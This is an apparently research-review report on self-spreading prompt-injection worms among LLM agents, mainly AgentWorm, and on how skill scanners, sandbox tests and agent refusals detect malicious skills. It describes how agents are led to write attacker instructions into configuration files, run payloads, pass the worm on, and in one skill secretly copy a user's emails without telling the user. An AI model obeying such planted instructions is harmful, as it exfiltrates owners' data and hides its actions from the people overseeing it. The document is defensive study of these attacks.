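*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described Morris II, a worm whose name recalls the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that draft replies automatically. Such an assistant stores every email and, when a new one arrives, adds the most relevant older emails to the model's context window. The attacker's email contains instructions for the model to copy the attack text into its reply and add personal details from the other emails. When the assistant later retrieves that email while answering somebody else, its reply includes the attack text and the stolen details. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle repeats.

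The worm's speed depended on how many old emails the assistant retrieved for each reply. With 5 to 15 emails, Google's Gemini Pro copied the attack every time it was retrieved, but the assistant retrieved the attacker's email only 5% to 10% of the time. With 20 to 30 emails, the assistant retrieved the attack more often, but the model copied it less reliably. Overall, the worm spread faster with 20 to 30 emails, reaching a new assistant once in every two to five emails received.

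Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II only in a laboratory, using an email program they had written and 50 emails from one author's account. In a revised version of the paper with the same main title, Cohen (2025) reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this work shows that such a worm is feasible but does not document one on public email.

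In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection spread through conversation and reached everyone in a town of 10 after 4.7 rounds on average, and everyone in a town of 50 after about 11.

These agents recalled only three memories at a time and favoured those the model had rated as important. The model normally rated the attack text 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three rounds. The infection spread through the towns only when the text also got the model to rate it a 10. Agents that forgot the text couldn't pass it on. AgentWorm avoids this problem because the infected agent writes the instructions into AGENTS.md, a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at every start.

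### How AgentWorm spreads

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) first published the worm as *ClawWorm*, with results from 1,800 trials on four models. The latest version of their paper renames it AgentWorm and adds a fifth model, which lowers the overall success rate from 64.5% to 63%.

An infection has three phases. In the persistence phase, the agent writes the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md. In the execution phase, it starts a new session and carries out the payload, the harmful part of the instructions. In the propagation phase, it passes the instructions to other agents during ordinary conversation.

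Suppose Cole's agent is already infected when Ana's agent joins the hiking club's chat. Cole's agent can start the first phase by three routes:

- **Web page:** it posts a link to a page of settings and asks Ana's agent to adopt them.
- **Skill:** it recommends a skill from ClawHub, and the skill's set-up notes tell Ana's agent to add lines to AGENTS.md.
- **Direct message:** it posts the lines in the chat and asks Ana's agent to copy them.

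Whichever route the worm takes, the new lines include a rule to do the same for other agents, so the worm can spread to any other chat that Ana's agent is in.

The attack does not require a bug in OpenClaw's code. In one published trace, the victim reasoned that it had to update AGENTS.md "as requested by Alice". Alice was just another agent in the chat, but the victim treated the request as part of its own set-up.

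Zhang and colleagues tried three payloads. The first collected information about the computer, the second used up computing resources, and the third fetched further instructions from a server the attacker controlled. The third payload would let an attacker change what the infected agents do without infecting them again.

### Results from 2,250 trials

Zhang and colleagues tested five models with three routes and three payloads, running 50 trials of each of the 45 combinations. Four of the models were among the ten that OpenClaw users chose most often on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. The fifth, Nemotron-3-Super, comes from NVIDIA and had different safety training.

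Each trial began with an uninfected victim. The infected agent had up to three attempts, of up to eight turns each, to persuade it. The researchers then checked AGENTS.md for the planted text, restarted the victim to see whether the payload ran, and gave it an ordinary request in a new channel to see whether its reply contained the worm's instructions. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

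| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

The skill route had a success rate at least 16 percentage points higher than the other two on every model except MiniMax-M2.5, which accepted almost anything. The difference was clearest with GLM-5, which resisted most web pages and direct messages but followed the skill's set-up notes nine times out of ten. A step that edits AGENTS.md probably looks less odd in a skill than in a message from a stranger.

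However, the 82% figure mainly measures whether an agent that already has the skill will follow it, run the payload and recommend the skill to others. Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment, so, unlike in a real attack, the victims did not have to find the skill on ClawHub, and the skill did not have to get past ClawHub's scanners.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the payload made no difference to success, which contradicts their own results. The payload that collected information succeeded in 69% of its 750 trials and the one that fetched orders in 57% of its 750, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When GLM-5 received the instructions by direct message, the rates were 62% and 16%. At least some models responded differently depending on what the instructions would do.

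Repeated attempts raised the success rate on every model, by between 8 and 24 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers, so that a victim that refuses once may comply the next time. This explanation fits the results for DeepSeek-V3.2. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, three attempts would succeed about 90% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the planted text in 92% of trials. For GLM-5, the same calculation from 48% gives 86%, well above the actual rate of 64%. GLM-5 tended to keep refusing once it had refused, so an attacker gains much less from repeated attempts against it than against DeepSeek-V3.2.

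The researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and none of them removed the text from AGENTS.md. Where an agent stores such text greatly affects how often the text spreads. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that had saved an attack in SOUL.md, which the program loads at every start, infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it.

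### Why a skill survives retelling

Zhang and colleagues next measured how far the worm could travel from agent to agent. They started 30 chains for each route and limited each chain to five hops.

| Route | Average chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

An infected agent that recommends a skill only has to get the skill's name right. The next agent then reads the attacker's original text from the skill's files, however many agents have passed the recommendation on. A web page works the same way. With a direct message, a model has to rewrite the instructions each time they are passed on, and models tend to paraphrase. In the experiment, an order from a "coordinator" turned into a suggestion from a peer and the details grew vaguer, so later victims had less reason to comply. This happened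 even though the infected agent asked each victim to paste back its new settings and compared them word by word with the original.

The results for MiniMax-M2.5, the default model in these experiments, show the size of this effect. In single trials, it passed the worm on 97% of the time by the skill route and 87% by the web route, and the per-hop rates in the chains were almost identical. By direct message, it passed the worm on 99% of the time in single trials but only 74% per hop in the chains. The retelling probably caused most of that 25-point drop.

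The gap could become much larger in chains longer than the five-hop limit. If the rate per hop stayed constant, a chain of direct messages would last about three hops on average and a chain of skill recommendations about 24, though nobody has tested chains that long.

The experiments in *Mind Viruses* show how much a message can change as agents pass it on. One message began as an argument for American dominance that stressed the agents' dependence on American technology. After passing through several agents, it had become a neutral note about the Linux system they ran on. Most of the messages that kept their meaning contained an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

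A fixed copy is also easier for defenders to find and remove. If ClawHub removes the skill, agents can no longer install it from later recommendations, but agents that already have it stay infected. Direct messages have no central copy to remove, and their changing wording makes them harder to find by searching for a known text.

### Agents that spread the worm without running it

AgentWorm puts two instructions in AGENTS.md, one to run the payload at the start of each session and one to pass the worm on whenever the agent writes in a shared channel. An agent can refuse the first and still obey the second. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", after people who spread a disease without falling ill.

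Kimi-K2.5 produced the clearest cases of silent carriers, agents that pass on the worm without running its payload. It wrote the planted text into AGENTS.md in 65% of trials but ran the payload in only 48%, because it often recognised the command as dangerous when the new session began. It passed the worm on in 55% of trials, so between 7% and 15% ended with a silent carrier. The lower figure is the percentage of trials in which it passed the worm on minus the percentage in which it ran the payload. The higher figure instead subtracts the percentage in which it completed all three phases.

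Agents that refused to run the payload still recommended the skill, probably because recommending a skill looks harmless. Blocking the payload protects an infected agent's owner but not the agents it talks to. In a separate test, the worm kept spreading even when the researchers blocked its commands entirely. An agent that spreads the worm without running the payload is also hard to notice, because nothing goes wrong on its own machine.

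The rates for the separate phases are slightly inconsistent. On MiniMax-M2.5, the planted text appeared in 96% of trials, the payload ran in 89% and the agent passed the worm on in 95%. If agents needed the planted text to run the payload or pass the worm on, they must have done both in at least 88% of trials, yet the reported rate of full success is 84%. Perhaps the search for the planted text missed some cases. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main results, but it is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points.

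### A model of an epidemic among 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then projected how the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number they say are in active use. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle and infects each with a probability equal to the success rate in the trials. With Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle on average, as long as nearly all other agents are clean. They also assumed that owners clean a fixed share of infected agents each cycle and that cleaned agents can be reinfected.

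The infected share settles where new infections and clean-ups balance. To find that point, Zhang and colleagues convert both to continuous rates. If each infected agent infects two others, one becomes three within a cycle, and the matching growth rate is ln 3, or 1.099. If owners clean 5% of infected agents, 95% remain, and the matching removal rate is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. When a share *i* of all agents has the worm, only 1 − *i* of the agents they meet can still catch it. The balance is therefore:

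1.099 × (1 − *i*) = 0.051

This gives *i* = 1 − 0.051/1.099 = 0.953, so about 95% of agents end up infected. If owners clean half of the infected agents in each cycle, the removal rate is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and the same formula gives 37%. Using 2 and 0.5 directly, without converting them to continuous rates, would give 75%.

Other values in the same formula show which assumptions carry the result:

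| Agents met per cycle | Success per meeting | Infected if owners clean 5% per cycle | Infected if owners clean 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% (MiniMax-M2.5) | 97% | 58% |
| 5 | 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 95% | 37% |
| 5 | 22% (Kimi-K2.5, first attempt only) | 93% | 7% |
| 2 | 40% | 91% | Worm dies out |
| 5 | 0.5% | Worm dies out | Worm dies out |

If owners are slow to clean up, the number of contacts hardly matters, because the worm reaches nearly every agent even with two per cycle. The success rate matters much more. With five contacts and 5% cleaned per cycle, the worm dies out once the success rate falls to about 1%. Attackers in the public contest on prompt injection succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Their attacks were different, so the last row is only an illustration, but agents running on a model that resistant might not sustain a worm.

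The model understates the danger in one respect, because it counts only infections in which the payload ran. Infected agents that don't run the payload also spread the worm. Counting every trial in which Kimi-K2.5 passed the worm on would raise its rate from 2 to 2.75 new infections per cycle.

Most of the other simplifications make the worm seem to spread faster than it would in practice. Zhang and colleagues chose the figure of five contacts without measuring it. They don't say how long a cycle lasts, so the model can't predict whether an outbreak would take days or months. A 40% success rate depends on up to 24 turns of conversation with each victim, which other members of a chat might notice. The test channel carried no other traffic, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the worm would spread more slowly on real channels, where other messages would compete for the victim's attention and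 people would sometimes step in.

All the agents in the experiment also ran on one computer and passed messages through OpenClaw's command line. Command-line messages normally come from the owner, so the victims may have had less reason to be suspicious than in a group chat, where OpenClaw labels the sender.

The model's weakest assumption is probably uniform mixing, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Ana's agent, for example, meets the same dozen hikers' agents every week. Once they all have the worm, it can spread further only through one that also belongs to another group. In the model, cleaned agents face the same risk of infection as before, but an owner who has just removed a worm may well change the agent's settings. The model also omits the possibility that ClawHub takes down the skill.

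*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how contact between agents affects the spread of a different worm. Its simulated agents met only through the documents that their owners exchanged. In 12 runs with 30 agents each, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. Some of this unevenness is inevitable in a small group, because each agent can catch the worm only once, which keeps the average number of infections caused per agent below one. The growth over time is better evidence that uneven contact slowed the worm. Agents infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, but the total rose steadily by about one agent every two time steps, rather than exponentially. The worm still reached at least 60% of the agents in every run.

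### The transfer to Hermes Agent

Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentWorm for Hermes Agent, a separate program from Nous Research, to test whether the worm depended on OpenClaw. Like OpenClaw, Hermes loads configuration files into the context window and installs skills from public sites. With MiniMax-M2.5 as the model, the adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

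Two features of Hermes account for most of the drop. First, Hermes scans a skill when the owner or agent installs it. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, so the researchers had to rewrite them. Second, the adapted worm's instructions stayed in the skill's own file, so they had no effect until a conversation led the agent to open that file, which never happened in some trials.

The 57% applies to an attacker who has already got past the scanner. Zhang and colleagues left out the web route because Hermes refuses to open addresses on a local network, where their test page was. That rule would not stop an attacker with an ordinary public website. All Hermes sessions on a machine share a single SOUL.md, which makes an infection worse because a change to that file affects every session.

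In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) provide independent evidence that the problem extends beyond one program. They sent a worm through three agent programs, which they do not name because the developers were still working on fixes. It travelled three hops within each program and three hops across different ones, with no human help after the first message. When they removed one program's permission to write files, the worm no longer survived a restart but could still spread. Their evidence is weaker than it appears because they report 100% compliance from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without giving the number of trials, and both models were small and already old by then.

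### Tests on newer models

AgentWorm tested five models, all dating from early 2026 or before and none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Zhang and colleagues also used fixed wording for the attack, so a model that resisted it might not resist different wording. Two later studies tested different worms on newer models, with mixed results.

*Mind Viruses* tested agents in pairs and wiped their context windows between meetings, so that an attack could survive only in files. A program refined the attack messages over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers planted the instructions in its own SOUL.md, it deleted them and warned the other agent, which none of the 90 restarted agents in the AgentWorm study did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so a more capable model isn't necessarily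 safer.

Agents with a task to do often failed to pass the attack on, and a short warning in SOUL.md about self-spreading messages stopped nearly all infections. In a local copy of Moltbook that the researchers built, none of their written messages spread. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after adding a script that overwrote the victim's SOUL.md. As with AgentWorm's skill, the attack worked better when it didn't rely on a model to repeat the text.

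The worm in *Share-Borne AI Virus* solves the retelling problem similarly. An infected agent sends each document it writes to the attacker's server, which returns it with a fresh copy of the attack. The researchers tested the worm on OpenClaw agents in simulated offices and households. The attacker's goal reached 98% of the agents' memories with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The chance that a chain continued after each hop was 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 71% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

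Luna was also far more expensive to attack, because the researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find wording that spread on it. They stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second agent. They expect that they would have succeeded there too with a larger budget, as they did with Luna. Stronger models seem to make a worm more expensive to develop but still possible, at least for attackers who can test against the model beforehand.

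*Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. They emerged while the company was training its own models to resist attacks, and OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

None of these studies repeats AgentWorm's malicious-skill attack on newer models. The nearest test cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, by Wu and colleagues, poisoned the skill files of coding agents. When they tried to spread the attack further through social media posts, it never reached a second hop.

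## What scanners and the agents themselves catch

In the AgentWorm experiment, the victims already had the malicious skill. On a marketplace, the skill would first have to get past a scanner, and an agent that received it could still refuse to follow it. In 2026 tests, scanners that caught most malicious skills usually flagged many harmless ones too, and most agents carried out harmful steps that looked like part of their task.

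### Searching, reading and running

Many scanners search a skill's files for known patterns, such as the fingerprint of a virus, the address of a criminal server or code that opens a password file. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it ignores context. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that Cisco's Skill Scanner reported code injection whenever a script called any Python function named "compile", including a harmless one that prepares text searches. Patterns work even worse on prose, because people can phrase the same instruction in many ways.

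Other scanners use a language model to read a skill's files and judge whether its behaviour fits its purpose. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which ordinary programs first list the sensitive things a skill does, such as running commands or contacting a server. A language model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need and compares that with the list. For example, network access makes sense for a skill that deploys software but is odd in one that formats documents.

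A scanner can also run the skill. It gives the skill to an agent in a test environment with fake passwords, then records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and where it sends data.

| Check | What it sees in code | What it sees in plain-language instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known patterns | Known malware and suspicious commands | Stock phrases and known web addresses |
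| Reading by a language model | What the code appears to do, and whether that fits the skill's purpose | What the text asks for, and whether that fits the skill's purpose |
| Running in a test environment | What the code does during the test | What an agent does after reading the text, if it follows it |

A scanner can detect some attacks only by considering a skill's text and code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose SKILL.md tells the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploads a file to a server. Backing up edits sounds sensible and many legitimate scripts upload files, but together the instruction and the script send the user's presentations to a stranger. Two scanners with fixed rules judged the skill harmless. Three that used language models either missed the attack or gave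 different verdicts depending on the model.

ClawHub combines pattern matching, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, none of which fully observes what a skill does when it runs. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners' results on 67,453 skills. Only 468 skills (0.69%) had flags from all three, and 81.9% of the skills with any flag were flagged by only one scanner. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, attribute the low overlap to the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal mainly finds malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector warns about what the instructions could lead an agent to do.

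ClawHub's final label was "malicious" for 206 skills, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. The final label comes from a language model that sees the scanners' results, so these counts don't prove that VirusTotal is better at recognising malicious skills. People had separately confirmed that some skills in the dataset were malicious, but Koc and colleagues left those labels out of the dataset's first version.

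### Accuracy on skills with known answers

Researchers measure a scanner's accuracy by running it on skills known to be malicious or harmless. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 91 malicious and 50 harmless skill packages.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, patterns only | 26 | 5 |
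| Liu and colleagues' scanner, patterns only | 31 | 7 |
| Liu and colleagues' scanner, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

The scanners that used language models did better than those that only matched patterns. However, Zhuang and colleagues wrote 81 of the 91 attacks and the instructions for the highest-scoring judge, so that judge may score lower on other people's attacks.

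The choice of test skills can greatly change a scanner's score. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They had collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sites and generated most of the rest. VirusTotal's recall, the share of malicious skills it caught, was 66 percentage points higher when they counted only the collected skills, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Two accounts had published 81% of the collected skills, so a scanner that recognised one campaign scored very well on them.

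The best scanner made for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks in code but did far worse on those in plain language. But when Guo and colleagues tested the attacks they had generated, 94.5% of those in code worked, compared with 75.8% of those in plain language, which need an agent to cooperate.

Zhao and colleagues compared eight scanners on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Their own scanner, SCS, translates a skill's instructions into short program-like statements to trace data from the text into the scripts and out to a server. It caught 95.2% of the malicious skills on average across five language models. Judging by its reported accuracy, it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector caught 88.2% and flagged about half of the harmless skills, although its findings are meant as advice about risk, not accusations. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which merges 13 public collections,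 found the same trade-off among ready-made scanners, where those with fewer false alarms missed many more malicious skills.

### 157 confirmed among 98,380

In January 2026, before the ClawHavoc campaign, Liu and colleagues downloaded 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub. They searched for malicious skills with pattern matching and a language model, and flagged 4,287 as suspicious.

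They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and access keys, and recorded its network traffic and file use. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it probably or definitely malicious. They confirmed 157 skills, or 0.16% of the total, and the sites later removed all of them.

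Of the 157 skills, 110 fetched and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's rules, often to collect passwords and keys. Another 16 tried to take control of the agent through its instructions without running outside code, and eight did both. One email skill secretly copied messages to an attacker and instructed the agent not to mention it. A single publisher released 85 of the 157, all copies of one template that imitated different well-known brands.

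The 157 confirmed malicious skills are best read as a minimum, and the true number could be much higher. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and would have missed any attack that waited longer or needed particular conditions. When Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, they classed 93.2% as containing triggers that had not fired, 1.9% as missed attacks and the rest as legitimate security tools. If every untriggered case were an attack, about 4% of all the skills would be malicious. But nobody has seen those triggers do harm, and Liu and colleagues report that most of the unconfirmed skills that did behave suspiciously were harmless tools.

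### Why most flags are false alarms

Two much larger percentages often appear beside the 0.16%. An earlier study by some of the same researchers flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% as critical. Neither study checked whether a skill's author meant harm or whether the suspicious code ever ran, so neither figure measures how many skills are malicious. A skill that reads an access key may be stealing it or just using it to log in to a service the owner wants to use. Cisco's 10.7% would be about 10,500 of the 98,380 skills. Even if those included all 157 confirmed cases, the confirmed cases would make up only 1.5% of the skills rated critical.

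False alarms outnumber real attacks when malicious skills are rare, even if the scanner is good. Take one that catches 88% of malicious skills and flags 4% of harmless ones, as AgentTrap's judge did. Among 100,000 skills at Liu and colleagues' rate, 160 are malicious and 99,840 are harmless. The scanner catches 141 of the 160 but also flags 3,994 harmless skills, so only 3.4% of its flags are correct. In general, if *p* is the malicious share, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless skills flagged, the correct share of flags is:

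*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Malicious share of skills | Source of the rate | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Liu and colleagues, two indexes, January | 141 | 3,994 | 3.4% |
| 0.95% | Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub, April | 836 | 3,962 | 17% |
| 12% | Koi Security, ClawHub, about 31 January | 10,560 | 3,520 | 75% |

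The same scanner would have worked well on ClawHub during ClawHavoc but poorly on the indexes that Liu and colleagues studied. Zhao and colleagues' rate comes from 627 confirmed malicious skills among 66,157. Two publishers account for 552 of the 627. One of them published 354, the same number that a single account uploaded on 31 January, so their April figure probably includes ClawHavoc skills. Without those two publishers, the rate falls to 0.11%, close to Liu and colleagues' figure.

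The 4% is uncertain because it rests on two errors in 50 skills, but Zhao and colleagues' search of ClawHub suggests it is realistic. SCS flagged 2,473 skills there, or 3.7% of the total, far fewer than its 24% false-alarm rate in the benchmark would predict. The benchmark rate may have been higher because the harmless set included some of ClawHub's most-installed skills, which may do more things that look risky. Test runs and manual review showed that about a quarter of the flagged skills were malicious.

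A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would therefore remove mostly harmless ones. Flags are more useful for choosing which skills a person should examine, which is how both research teams used them. A clean result is usually right, but mainly because most skills are harmless. At the 0.16% rate, the scanner in the example would pass 19 malicious skills among nearly 96,000, and an attacker can keep revising a skill until the scanner passes it.

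### SkillDetonate

In a July 2026 test, Ji, Xu and colleagues disguised malicious skills and got them past most scanners that only read files (*Cloak and Detonate*, 2026). Their alternative, SkillDetonate, runs a skill with an agent in a sandbox and judges it by what happens in the operating system, because even a skill that looks innocent has to read a password and send it somewhere to steal it.

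Whenever the agent opens a sensitive file, SkillDetonate gives the agent a numbered marker in place of the real contents. It then follows the marker through other files, programs and network connections. The marker also lets SkillDetonate track data through the context window, which ordinary monitoring tools can't do. If the model writes the marker into a message, the data must have come from the sensitive file. When a skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate has the agent follow those too.

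SkillDetonate then applies two rules. Marked data must not go to any address outside an approved list, and the skill must not write outside permitted folders or install programs from untrusted sources. The marker mainly reduces false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate flagged 16% of harmless skills instead of 2%, because many of them open a sensitive file or use the network for legitimate reasons.

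SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark and 87% of 622 real malicious skills. Its 2% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, based on three errors in tests of 50 harmless skills in three versions each. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, only about 6.5% of the skills it flagged would be malicious, given the 87% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate.

SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate may also be too high. Ji and colleagues started with the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues had collected and left out 81 whose harmful part they couldn't reproduce in a Linux sandbox. A marketplace would have to scan skills like those too, and if SkillDetonate missed all 81, its rate would fall to 77%. Ji and colleagues argue instead that leaving them out makes the reported rate a minimum. On the real skills in their original form, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% and SkillDetonate 87.6%,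 so running skills to test them works best alongside pattern matching.

Most misses happened because the test agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Refusing protects that agent's own machine but leaves the scanner nothing to detect, and another owner's agent might comply. Other attacks needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked. Ji and colleagues also expect attackers to write skills that behave well when they detect a test. Some harm breaks neither rule. The Money-radar skill, which steered users towards the publisher's referral links, would probably pass, and so would a skill whose outside set-up page changed after the test.

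A run takes about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Scanning the 85,000 skills on ClawHub would take roughly 150 days on one machine, or a day on 150 machines.

### Whether agents refuse harmful skills

A skill that passes every scanner still needs an agent to carry out its instructions. Many defences against prompt injection teach models to ignore instructions in text that should contain only data, such as emails. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that this helps little with skills, which consist of instructions. The agent has to decide which instructions are bad.

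The researchers added potentially harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used them, for 202 combinations of instruction and task. In 76 of these, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. In the other 126, the harm depended on context. For example, an instruction to back up each presentation to an outside server is fine if the user's company runs the server but theft if a stranger does.

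Agents refused plainly harmful instructions more often than context-dependent ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 9% of the plainly harmful instructions and 41% of the context-dependent ones, while Gemini 3 Flash carried out 62% and 79%. Larger models weren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46% of the plainly harmful instructions, about five times as many as the smaller Haiku. Agents were also more likely to carry out harmful instructions in scripts, which they often ran without reading.

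Schmotz and colleagues then added a rule to the system prompt that either allowed or prohibited the context-dependent step. On average across three models, prohibiting the step reduced how often agents took it from 47% with no rule to 26%, and agents allowed to take the step did so only 43% of the time.

Language models that screened the skills before use made a similar mistake. They approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the altered ones, but most of the models kept rejecting the altered skills even after a policy had authorised the added step. A marketplace's scanner has even less information, because it has no access to the owner's policy.

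AgentTrap tests whether agents resist attacks that look like a normal part of the work. In each of its 91 malicious tasks, the user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck, and the skill's usual procedure includes a harmful step. Zhuang and colleagues counted a refusal only if the agent reached that step and then stopped or contained it. They ran some models in their companies' own agent programs and others in a minimal one.

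| Model | Agent program | Attack succeeded (of 91) | Agent refused or blocked it (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 |

In the remaining tasks, the agent never reached the harmful step or left no clear evidence either way. GPT-5.3 Codex avoided 37 of the 91 attacks but refused only two, so it avoided most of them through luck or by failing to follow the skill. Only Sonnet 4.6 refused more attacks than it carried out, and in Claude Code it did so without refusing any of the 50 harmless tasks.

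The agent program also affects the results. In the minimal program, fewer attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded (17), but it also refused fewer (30), because it often didn't reach the harmful step. A Haiku model was the most resistant in Skill-Inject, but Haiku did badly in AgentTrap, so a good result on one set of attacks is weak evidence about another.

Agents were best at spotting hidden text and open attempts to override their rules. They were worst at refusing changes to configuration files, system settings and connections to outside tools. Such changes, which include AgentWorm's edit to AGENTS.md, look like ordinary setup.

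The models in both tests date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more. The improvement should be greatest for plainly harmful instructions. Even a very capable model cannot determine whether a backup server belongs to Ana's hiking club unless its context window contains evidence of who owns the server.

### Harmless skills that do harm together

Sometimes skills that contain nothing to refuse individually can leak data when combined. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one skill that loads settings, including access keys, from a file and another that sends whatever data it receives to an outside address. Each is useful and does what it claims to do. But if an agent passes the first skill's output to the second, the second sends the keys to the outside address.

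Zhou and colleagues treat a skill's capabilities as a set and list every order in which an agent could use them. The list is "read" with only the loader and "send" with only the sender. With both, it also includes "read, then send", which is the theft. Checking the loader or the sender alone cannot find that sequence, because it exists only when the agent has both.

Researchers chose 560 pairs from 4,000 public skills because their combined capabilities would allow one of eight kinds of attack. Each of three scanners passed about 98% of the skills. When the agent received an ordinary request, 17% of the unmodified pairs caused the harm, compared with 3% of randomly chosen pairs. When the request hinted at how to connect the two skills, the chosen pairs caused harm 28% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 10% with GPT-4o-mini.

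These rates assume a powerful attacker who picks both skills and writes the request. The random pairs better represent an owner who installs skills for their own reasons. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical danger. When one skill vouched for another, agents on most of the models tested installed the harmful one more than 83% of the time.

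The skills may also matter less than they seem to. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful request the same and changed only which skills were installed. Agents complied most often when no skills were installed. An OpenClaw agent that can run any command can already read a file and send it, so a skill that loads files and another that sends them add nothing it couldn't already do. Combinations of skills should matter more for an agent whose owner has limited it to a few approved tools.

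Wang and colleagues also scanned a whole registry for risky combinations, and human reviewers judged only 18.2% of the flagged ones to be real risks. Running every combination to test it is impractical for a marketplace, because ClawHub's 85,000 skills form about 3.6 billion pairs. An owner has far fewer pairs to test. If Ana has 30 skills and installs another, she adds 30 pairs, which a program could run in about 77 minutes at SkillDetonate's speed. Testing only pairs would miss any attack that needed three skills.

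## Signing skills and recording where they came from

Someone can change a skill after a scanner has passed it. A signature lets the owner check that the files are exactly the ones a particular publisher approved. NVIDIA, which supplies one of ClawHub's scanners, also signs its own skills and has published the whole procedure.

### Hashes and signatures

ClawHub computes a fingerprint, called a hash, for each skill. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, which for SHA-256 is usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. No publicly known method can produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that a file has not changed.

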